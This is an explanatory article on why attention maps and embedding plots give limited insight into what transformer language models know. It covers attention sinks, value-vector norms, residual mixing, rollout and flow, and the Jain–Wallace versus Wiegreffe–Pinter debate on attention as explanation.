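# Why attention maps and embedding plots give limited understanding of what language models know

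## What an attention map and an embedding plot show

Attention maps and embedding plots are two common pictures of the inside of a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. An attention map covers a single input, usually one sentence, and shows how much each word draws on each of the others as the model processes it. An embedding plot shows many inputs as dots and is meant to put two dots close together when the model's internal vectors for them are similar. Researchers have offered both as evidence of what models learn about grammar and word meaning, but have disagreed for years about whether the pictures support such claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the argument over attention to the period after 2017, when a new model design made attention easy to draw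 and critics soon asked whether it explained anything.

### Tokens, layers and the running vector

Software first splits a text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The paper used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. This list had 512 entries in the first transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

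The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from some token positions to others. Its feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives: each computes an update and adds it on. If $h_0$ is the starting embedding, the vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum, which Barez and colleagues write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

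$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Many papers call it the embedding, at any layer, but Elhage and colleagues dislike that usage because they believe the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens too. In a plot, a dot labeled "cat" stands for whatever the layers have gathered at the position of "cat", some of which may concern the rest of the sentence.

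### One attention head, worked by hand

For every position, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another together determine how much the first takes from the second. The value is the content it takes. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

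$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^\top$ gives one score for each pair of positions. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for the sake of training: long vectors tend to have large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the model hardly learns.

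Take the input "The cat sleeps" and a head with $d_k = 4$, using invented numbers. The query at "sleeps" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys and values are:

| Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| sleeps | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding up gives scores of 0 for "The", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "sleeps". Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ leaves 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11, so the weights come to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The head now mixes the values in those shares:

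$$0.09\,(1,0) + 0.67\,(0,2) + 0.24\,(1,1) = (0.33,\ 1.58)$$

The head's last step at "sleeps" is to multiply this result by another learned matrix, which gives a vector as long as the embedding. The model then adds this vector to the running vector at that position.

The same calculation runs for the other two tokens. In a model of the GPT family, which predicts the next token, a position can draw only on itself and on what came before. "The" must then give its whole weight to itself. If the query at "cat" is (0, 2, 0, 0), its scaled scores are 1 for "The" and 0 for "cat", and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The head's complete set of weights for this input is:

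| From ↓ to → | The | cat | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – |
| cat | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| sleeps | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Each layer of a transformer runs multiple attention heads in parallel, eight in the original design. Each head has its own matrices and therefore produces its own table of attention weights. Barez and colleagues list newer variants, including grouped-query attention in Meta's Llama 3 and multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3, but these also produce a table of weights for each head.

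### From weights to a picture

A heatmap shades each cell of that table according to its weight. A line diagram lists the tokens in two columns and connects each token on the left to each token on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool that draws line diagrams with a colour for each head. BertViz can also show every head of a model in a grid of thumbnails, which is useful because a model can have hundreds of heads. BERT-Large, which Google released in 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 maps for each input, containing 153,600 weights in total for a sentence of 20 tokens.

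People who read these maps learn to recognise shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Vig found a head in which each word gives its weight to the word before it, and others that pick out list items, verbs or acronyms. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) catalogues such patterns, linking diagonals to induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it) and vertical stripes to heads that pick out rare tokens. Vig remarks that weight on the first token is likely "null attention", now called an attention sink, where a position receives much weight although the head takes little content from it. The map also omits the value vectors (the right-hand column of the first table above), which Vig left for future work.

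Attention heatmaps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a system that translated English into French and computed, for each French word it produced, a set of weights over the English words. The paper showed these weights as a grid of grey squares, with brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay along the diagonal because the two languages mostly share a word order, but they correctly left the diagonal where the order differs. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European", although it had not been trained on word alignments. The paper printed four such grids, three of them for sentences chosen at random from the medium-length test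 sentences with no unknown words. Many later papers did not choose their examples at random.

The attention map was a success, and it could be checked because linguists already had an independent idea of which word translates which. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) made that comparison more systematically and found that attention follows word alignment closely in some cases, but in others gives weight to context words that affect the translation. Most uses of attention maps since then have had no independent standard to check them against.

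### From vectors to a scatter plot

To make an embedding plot, a researcher runs a collection of inputs through the model and takes one vector from each at a chosen layer. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. An algorithm reduces the vectors to two coordinates each, and each input is plotted as a dot. The dots' colours usually come from labels that the researcher supplies, such as the dictionary sense of a word.

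Most embedding plots use one of three algorithms to reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. t-SNE, introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), is designed to keep each vector's close neighbours close. UMAP, introduced in *UMAP* (McInnes et al., 2018), links each vector to a set number of nearest neighbours and is designed to preserve those links and some of the larger layout. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and better at preserving the larger layout. All three lose information, and t-SNE can badly distort the distances between clusters. The choice of algorithm can also affect whether clusters appear at all. *LayerFlow* (2025) plotted uses of the word "strike" from the middle layers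 of BERT, and three distinct clusters appeared with UMAP but not with PCA.

The other choices in making an embedding plot are just as open. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), which studies four English sentence patterns, represents each sentence by the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. Someone studying a single word would use the vector at that word instead. The paper repeats the plot at every layer, once with t-SNE and once with multidimensional scaling, which preserves all pairwise distances as closely as possible.

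*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early success in using embedding plots to separate a word's meanings. The paper's program takes a word, finds 1,000 sentences containing it in the opening passages of Wikipedia articles, runs them through BERT and plots the word's 1,000 vectors with UMAP. The dots for "die" formed three distinct clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the dots were also arranged in an order related to the number of people dying.

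Coenen and colleagues also tested how well the vectors distinguish word senses. They averaged the vectors for each known sense of a word, then assigned new occurrences to the nearest average, using the full vectors rather than the flattened ones in the plot. On a standard test of word senses, this method had an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100, compared with 70.1 for an earlier model, ELMo, and 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense. So the vectors do carry information about word sense, but a reader who had seen only the plot of "die" would probably have expected a lead of more than about six points over always guessing the most common sense.

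Labels that seem natural to a researcher may also fail to match any clusters. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) labelled 1,518 tokens from fiction as concerning time, space, causality or character, then used an algorithm to sort their full BERT vectors into twelve clusters. Agreement between clusters and labels was 0.081, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Eleven of the twelve clusters consisted mostly of character tokens.

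### Why the pictures spread

Attention maps are popular partly because they are easy to produce. Attention weights are a by-product of running the model, need no further training or labelling, and are already attached to words that anyone can read. Vaswani and colleagues presented interpretability as a "side benefit" of their design and printed line diagrams in an appendix, including one of two heads that seemed to connect "its" to the thing it referred to. Plotting internal vectors goes back further. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces it to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 clustered the internal states of small networks and found that words grouped by lexical category. By 2022, both attention maps and embedding plots were standard. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) compared seven broad visualisation systems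 for transformers, and all seven covered both.

Many users have modest aims for attention maps and embedding plots. For *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building their own tool. One valued visualisation as a way to "formulate hypotheses to test", and another hoped to catch a model relying on the wrong part of an input even when its answer was right. Forming hypotheses doesn't require the picture to be a faithful account of the model, though catching such errors requires a little more faithfulness.

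### From the picture to what the model knows

Stronger claims need a chain of inference, as one of Vig's examples shows. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and followed it with either "She" or "He". In one head, much of the attention from "She" went to "nurse", while "He" gave more attention to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model may encode gender bias and that the tool had found a possible source of it. A researcher who uses pictures like this one, or like the plot of "die", to draw conclusions about what a model knows has to assume some or all of the following.

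1. The weight shows influence. A thick line from "She" to "nurse" has to mean that "nurse" affected what the model did next. Bahdanau and colleagues made this assumption openly when they wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source word.
2. The plot shows the geometry. Gaps and groupings on the page have to correspond to gaps and groupings among vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.
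3. The example stands for all inputs. Vig's claim about bias rests on a pair of sentences, and the plot of "die" on a single word. Yeh and colleagues point out that with most attention tools an analyst can check a pattern only by going through other inputs one at a time, and Belinkov and Glass found that evaluations of such visualisations often went no further than selected examples.
4. What the model encodes, it knows. Even if information about word sense is present in the vectors, the model has to do something with it before "knows" is the right word, and that verb has more than one sense.

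Interpreting an attention map relies on the assumption about weights, and interpreting an embedding plot relies on the one about geometry. Both also rely on the other two assumptions, and any of the four can fail while the rest hold.

Studying the picture more closely will not settle these questions, so researchers use other tools. In ablation, they remove or blank a component, such as a single head, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measure the effect on the output. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from the embeddings. Barez and colleagues firmly distinguish ablation and patching, which intervene in the model and can support claims about cause, from probes, which on their own can show only that the information can be read from the embeddings.

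## What an attention weight leaves out

The thickness of a line in an attention map shows the attention weight, which is only one of two factors that determine how much a head takes from a position. The other is the value vector, which the map omits, so a thick line doesn't necessarily mean that one word influenced another. The map also doesn't show that most of the vector at each position bypasses attention, or that after a few layers this vector contains information from several words.

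### Weight and contribution

A head ends by adding up the weighted value vectors and multiplying the sum by an output matrix. Applying the output matrix to each value vector first and adding afterwards gives the same result. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that position $j$ supplies after both matrices, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Position $j$ therefore contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose length is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

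Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a comma whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a noun whose transformed vector has length 5. The comma contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the noun contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The map draws the line to the comma four times as thick, even though the noun contributes more than twelve times as much.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in the smaller version of BERT, which has 144 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a typical head, the lengths of the transformed vectors varied by about 22% around their average, too little to reverse most comparisons between a thick line and a thin one. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

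The mismatch between weight and contribution is largest for a few kinds of token. BERT's separator token marks where each passage ends. For that token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to take the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was weaker for commas and periods (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary tokens (−0.06). The weight is a rough guide to contribution for most words but a bad one for separators, which often have the thickest lines on the map.

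Vector length also reflects how common a word is, which attention weights barely do. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how often they occur in BERT's training text and found that rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT does give common words less influence, but someone who studied only its attention maps would probably conclude that it does not.

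Translation again offers an outside standard. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution, which also counts the vectors. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two programs built for word alignment scored 28.4% and 21.0%. Contributions gave better alignments than one of these programs, but weights alone were not much worse.

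### Attention sinks

Separators receive so much weight because of softmax, which forces the weights in each row to add up to 1. A head that links direct objects to their verbs has nothing useful to copy when the current word is not a direct object, but it must still put its weight somewhere. If it spread the weight evenly over 100 tokens, it would add an average of the whole text to the running vector. Training can produce a less harmful arrangement, in which one position has a key that scores well against almost any query and a value vector close to zero. Most of the weight then goes to that position, called an attention sink, and the head adds very little to the running vector.

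Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, described the pattern before it had that name. They ran BERT on 1,000 segments from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. The separator token occurs twice in each segment, so an even split would give it about 1/64 of the weight. In layers 6 to 10, it received more than half.

Clark and colleagues thought the separator was more likely a "no-op", a place for a head to put weight when its function does not apply. If it instead gathered a summary of the passage for other heads to read, heads working at the separator's own position should draw on the whole passage, but they put more than 90% of their weight on the two separators. One head that fits the "no-op" explanation links direct objects to their verbs. It gave the verb the largest weight for 87% of direct objects, against 40% for the best rule that always picks a word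 at a fixed distance, while words other than nouns mostly pointed to the separator. Clark and colleagues also computed how much BERT's prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weights on the separator would make hardly any difference. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found a year later explain why.

In models of the GPT family the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker that opens every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8:

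| Model | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, nearly four in five attention maps consist mainly of one bright column. A head in Google's Gemma 7B shows what the column means. The head puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening marker otherwise. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

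Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need sinks. Each attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and unchecked mixing through a hundred layers would make the vectors too alike to be useful. A head that puts its weight on a sink does almost no mixing. When the researchers changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on 128-token texts and became more common as the length increased, although the models predicted text about equally well. This fits the theory, but a longer text also gives each head more irrelevant positions to avoid, so the simpler no-op account might predict the same trend.

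Models of different designs produce sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 by disabling parts of the model one at a time. In the intact model, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average weight of 0.56. Blanking the first token's embedding left the average at 0.56, so the word itself hardly matters. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark its position, and giving the first position the vector meant for the second cut the average to 0.02. The model adds a constant to every query as well. The key at the first position closely matches this constant, which raises its score whatever word the query comes from. Setting the constant to zero reduced the average to 0.25. Other transformers lack one or another of these components and still develop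 sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism.

*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sink moves from step to step in diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. A reader therefore cannot just ignore the first column of the attention map. Value vectors at sinks were shorter than elsewhere but far from zero, with average lengths of 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. With LLaDA's averages, a sink with a weight of 0.8 would contribute a vector of length 1.9, while all the other positions together could contribute at most 1.5.

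### Whether sinks carry information

Researchers disagree about what that remaining content is. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations. The sink may be a null position for heads with no token worth attending to, or it may be a place where the model stores information for later use.

There is a strong argument for the null interpretation when the sink is a fixed opening marker in a GPT-style model. The first token can draw only on itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) makes this point but also cites recent work suggesting that sinks can carry global information and shape what a model generates. The two claims are compatible if they concern different sinks. A sink later in the text can collect information from everything before it, and a sink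 in a model that reads in both directions can collect information from anywhere in the text.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the effect of giving the first token more information by letting it draw on the entire prompt at one layer, without retraining the model. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four models that process images and text, compared with the same prompts and no intervention. The first token also became less dominant over the other positions. The gains are small, but they suggest that later positions read the sink's content and can use it when it is informative.

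A thick line to a sink is poor evidence that the model uses the word there, but even an empty sink affects the model, because it holds weight that heads would otherwise have to put on positions with real content. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that all began with the opening marker, then removed the marker at test time. The share of heads with a sink (here, an average weight above 0.3) fell from 91% to almost zero, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

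Designers have tried to give heads another way to do nothing. One method adds a gate that can shut off a head's output, which removes the reason for a sink. Another, used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, adds a learned sink outside the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial of the learned sink in which some heads moved their weight to it and others kept using the first token. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

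### Lines that join mixtures

In the first layer, each vector that a head reads comes from one token. From the second layer on, a vector can mix material from several tokens. In the invented head for "The cat sleeps", "cat" gave 0.73 of its weight to "The". After that layer, the vector at "cat" includes material from "The", so a line from "sleeps" to "cat" in the next layer could reflect either word. Transformers work partly through this mixing, since some heads read features that earlier heads have left at a position. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that many published visualisations treat such lines as links between individual words, even though the vectors they connect are mixtures.

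The amount of mixing in one layer is smaller than an attention map suggests. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, asked how much of the vector at a position comes from other positions after the attention step. They compared the lengths of the two parts, adding one component of the layer at a time:

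| What the calculation includes | Average share from other positions in BERT |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85% |
| The same, plus the running vector that bypasses attention | 22% |
| The same, plus the rescaling step (layer normalisation) | 19% |

The attention heads add a fairly small update to the large vector already at each position, so most of what leaves the layer was there before. The attention weights don't show that vector, so on their own they give the impression that nearly everything at a position comes from its neighbours.

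But small amounts add up over many layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers kept 81% of what it received, about 8% of the original would remain at the end. This is only a rough estimate, because vector lengths are not true shares, but it agrees with what Brunner and colleagues found by another method. They reported strong mixing by the later layers, though a position's own token typically remained the largest single contributor. In a passage of a hundred tokens, 8% can still be the largest share because the rest is divided among the other 99.

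In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention maps to find relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on the method when they tested its assumptions. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had fallen substantially. They infer that later vectors no longer correspond to individual tokens, so a line between two of them in an attention map cannot show a relation between two words.

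A fall in cosine similarity between a token's original embedding and its later vectors is weak evidence that the token has become harder to recognise. Cosine compares directions, and a layer could rotate every vector in the same way, lowering all the similarities without making any token harder to recognise. To allow for this, Brunner and colleagues trained a function to map later vectors back to the original embeddings, then checked whether the nearest token in the sentence was the right one. It usually was, though less reliably in later layers. But even if "cat" can be recognised in a vector, a head reading that vector may not use the "cat" part.

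Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and then drew the maps again. The maps still appeared linguistically structured. If that holds up, a map that looks like grammar is no evidence that the model is processing grammar. But the paper describes both attention experiments only in words, without cosine values, the number of maps or a measure of how structured a map looked before and after the shuffling. The result is a good reason to distrust judging maps by eye, but it does not show how often such judgments are wrong. Counts such as the 87% for direct objects are less exposed to this problem because they compare a head with labelled sentences and a simple baseline.

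### Corrections and what they still omit

The simplest correction is to plot the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2020. Sinks then mostly fade from the map, but the map still leaves out direction. If two contributions of length 1 point in opposite directions, they cancel out, and the corrected map would show two strong lines even though the head had added nothing.

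Brunner and colleagues proposed a different correction, based on the fact that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three positions have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the rest of the model receives the same number from two different attention maps. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives generally exist once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT). Their "effective attention" subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, which removes BERT's peak on the separator in the middle layers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof ignores the limited size of the key vectors, which restricts the weights a head can produce, and proposes designs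 whose weights are easier to determine from the output.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced two methods that trace a line in a late layer back to the input words, which neither of these corrections does. Both methods average the heads in each layer, then average the result with a table in which every token puts all its weight on itself. This table represents the running vector that bypasses attention. One of the two, attention rollout, then multiplies the tables of successive layers together.

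Take the head for "The cat sleeps" again and suppose that two layers in a row have its weights. After the half-and-half step, the row for "sleeps" is 0.045 for "The", 0.335 for "cat" and 0.62 for itself, and "cat" gives 0.365 to "The". Material from "The" can reach "sleeps" by three routes, and rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results:

$$0.045 \times 1 + 0.335 \times 0.365 + 0.62 \times 0.045 \approx 0.20$$

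The second layer's map shows a weight of only 0.09 from "sleeps" to "The". Rollout gives 0.20, mostly because of information that passes through "cat". Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities, so each route carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The three routes carry 0.045, 0.335 and 0.045, a total of about 0.43.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, recorded how much the model's confidence in the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the fourth layer, raw weights did no better than chance (−0.09) and flow again reached 0.70. The improvement did not carry over to a DistilBERT model that classified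 the sentiment of film reviews, where no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

Both methods rest on assumptions that later measurements contradict. The half-and-half mixture implies that about 49% of a BERT vector comes from other positions at each layer, far above the 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2021. Rollout and flow also use raw weights, so they give a sink full credit for content it does not supply. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned that both methods would favour the start of the text in GPT-family models, where every later token can see the early ones. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adds that flow takes too much computation for large language models and that rollout gives the same answer whichever output one wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still relies on rollout, states that it uses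 "influence" to mean only what the rollout calculation encodes, not the exact course of the model's internal vectors.

All the methods so far leave out the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical layer. These networks process each position separately, but they can still change which words matter, because the vector they receive already mixes information from several words, and they can strengthen one word's contribution and suppress another's. Their output is difficult to divide among the input words because the networks are not linear. Suppose one step replaces negative numbers with zero, and two words supply 3 and −2. Together they give 1, but processed separately they would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

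*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) handles this with integrated gradients, a method that follows the output as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values and gives each input a share. In the example, the shares are 3 and −2, which correctly add up to 1. The paper then compares the map before and after each component, on a scale where 0 means the ranking of the cells did not change. The feed-forward networks scored 0.21 on average in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalisation, which most people would regard as a technical detail, scored 0.27 and 0.38. The components also partly undid one another's effects, so a map that includes the feed-forward network but not the steps after it can overstate the change.

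Even with all these corrections, an attention map covers only one layer. A large contribution vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use, which is one reason researchers have argued over whether attention can explain a model's predictions.

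## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People often treat an attention map as a reason for an output. For example, they might say a model called a film review negative because it put so much weight on the word "waste". Abdelhalim and colleagues noted in 2026 that many studies and visualisation tools still treat attention weights as a measure of how much one token influences another. Since 2019, researchers have tested this idea by changing the weights and checking whether the output changes, first on small text classifiers and later on models that generate text. They still disagree about what the results mean.

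### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it identifies what actually caused the output, and plausible if it convinces the people who read it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

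Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions may be unfaithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers that come with sensible-looking heatmaps and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model without relying on human opinions of the explanation.

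### Jain and Wallace's two premises

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, two things should be true:

1. Agreement: the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Exclusivity: different weights should produce a different output. Otherwise two conflicting maps would explain the same prediction equally well.

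They tested both on small models that classify texts, answer questions or compare two sentences. Most of these models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and computes a vector for each position. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. They scored agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means both rank the words in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. They also tried a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, without using its neighbours. The ranges below cover the different classes in each dataset.

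| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Simple averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

Deleting one word at a time gave similarly weak correlations for the recurrent models. A rank correlation counts every word, so noise in the order of many irrelevant words could be lowering the figures. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that the same noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and deletion, which was generally much higher. They allow that attention may agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

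To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace used a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model scored it 0.01, or strongly negative, and put much of its attention weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same. They found a set that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction.

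### Why the encoder matters

The contrast between the two encoders suggests why the weights could change so much without affecting the output. Suppose the output layer adds up weighted evidence from each word, and a total of −4.6 gives a score of 0.01 while a total of 0 gives 0.5. With the simple encoder, the evidence might be −20 at "waste" and 0 everywhere else. A weight of 0.23 on "waste" then gives a total of −4.6 and a score of 0.01. If that weight moves to "was", the total rises to 0 and the score rises to 0.5.

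A recurrent encoder can spread the same evidence over the whole review, because the vector at each position may contain information from any other word. In the extreme case, every position carries evidence of −4.6, and any weights that add up to 1 give a score of −4.6. The map could then highlight any word without changing the score. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem was this mixing, which also happens in transformers.

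### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence against agreement convincing but objected to the exclusivity premise for two reasons. First, a trained part of the model computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, an explanation need not be the only possible one, since different weights can easily give the same output for an average IMDB review of 179 tokens.

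Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models for up to six of the same classification tasks.

The simplest test gave every position the same attention weight. This barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on the two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The score fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does not need attention, changing the attention weights cannot show much about whether they explain its predictions, so both news datasets were dropped. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups.

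Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights stayed similar on SST. On the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising.

The third test imposed one model's attention weights on another model, which processed each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the second model. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, described below.

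| Weights imposed on the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This avoided their own objection to inserted weights, and it worked. On IMDB, an adversary scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with weights that differed by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. Except on SST, the adversaries lost accuracy if their weights moved as far from the original's as those in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. The adversaries' weights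 were also poor guides for the word-by-word model on three of the four tasks.

The third test is weaker evidence for faithfulness than it may seem. It shows that the recurrent model's weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not that the model relied on those words. The adversary whose weights scored only 0.700 as guides on IMDB had an F1 of 0.905 on its own predictions. It evidently relied on positions whose words were not much use on their own, as one would expect if the encoder had spread the evidence across positions.

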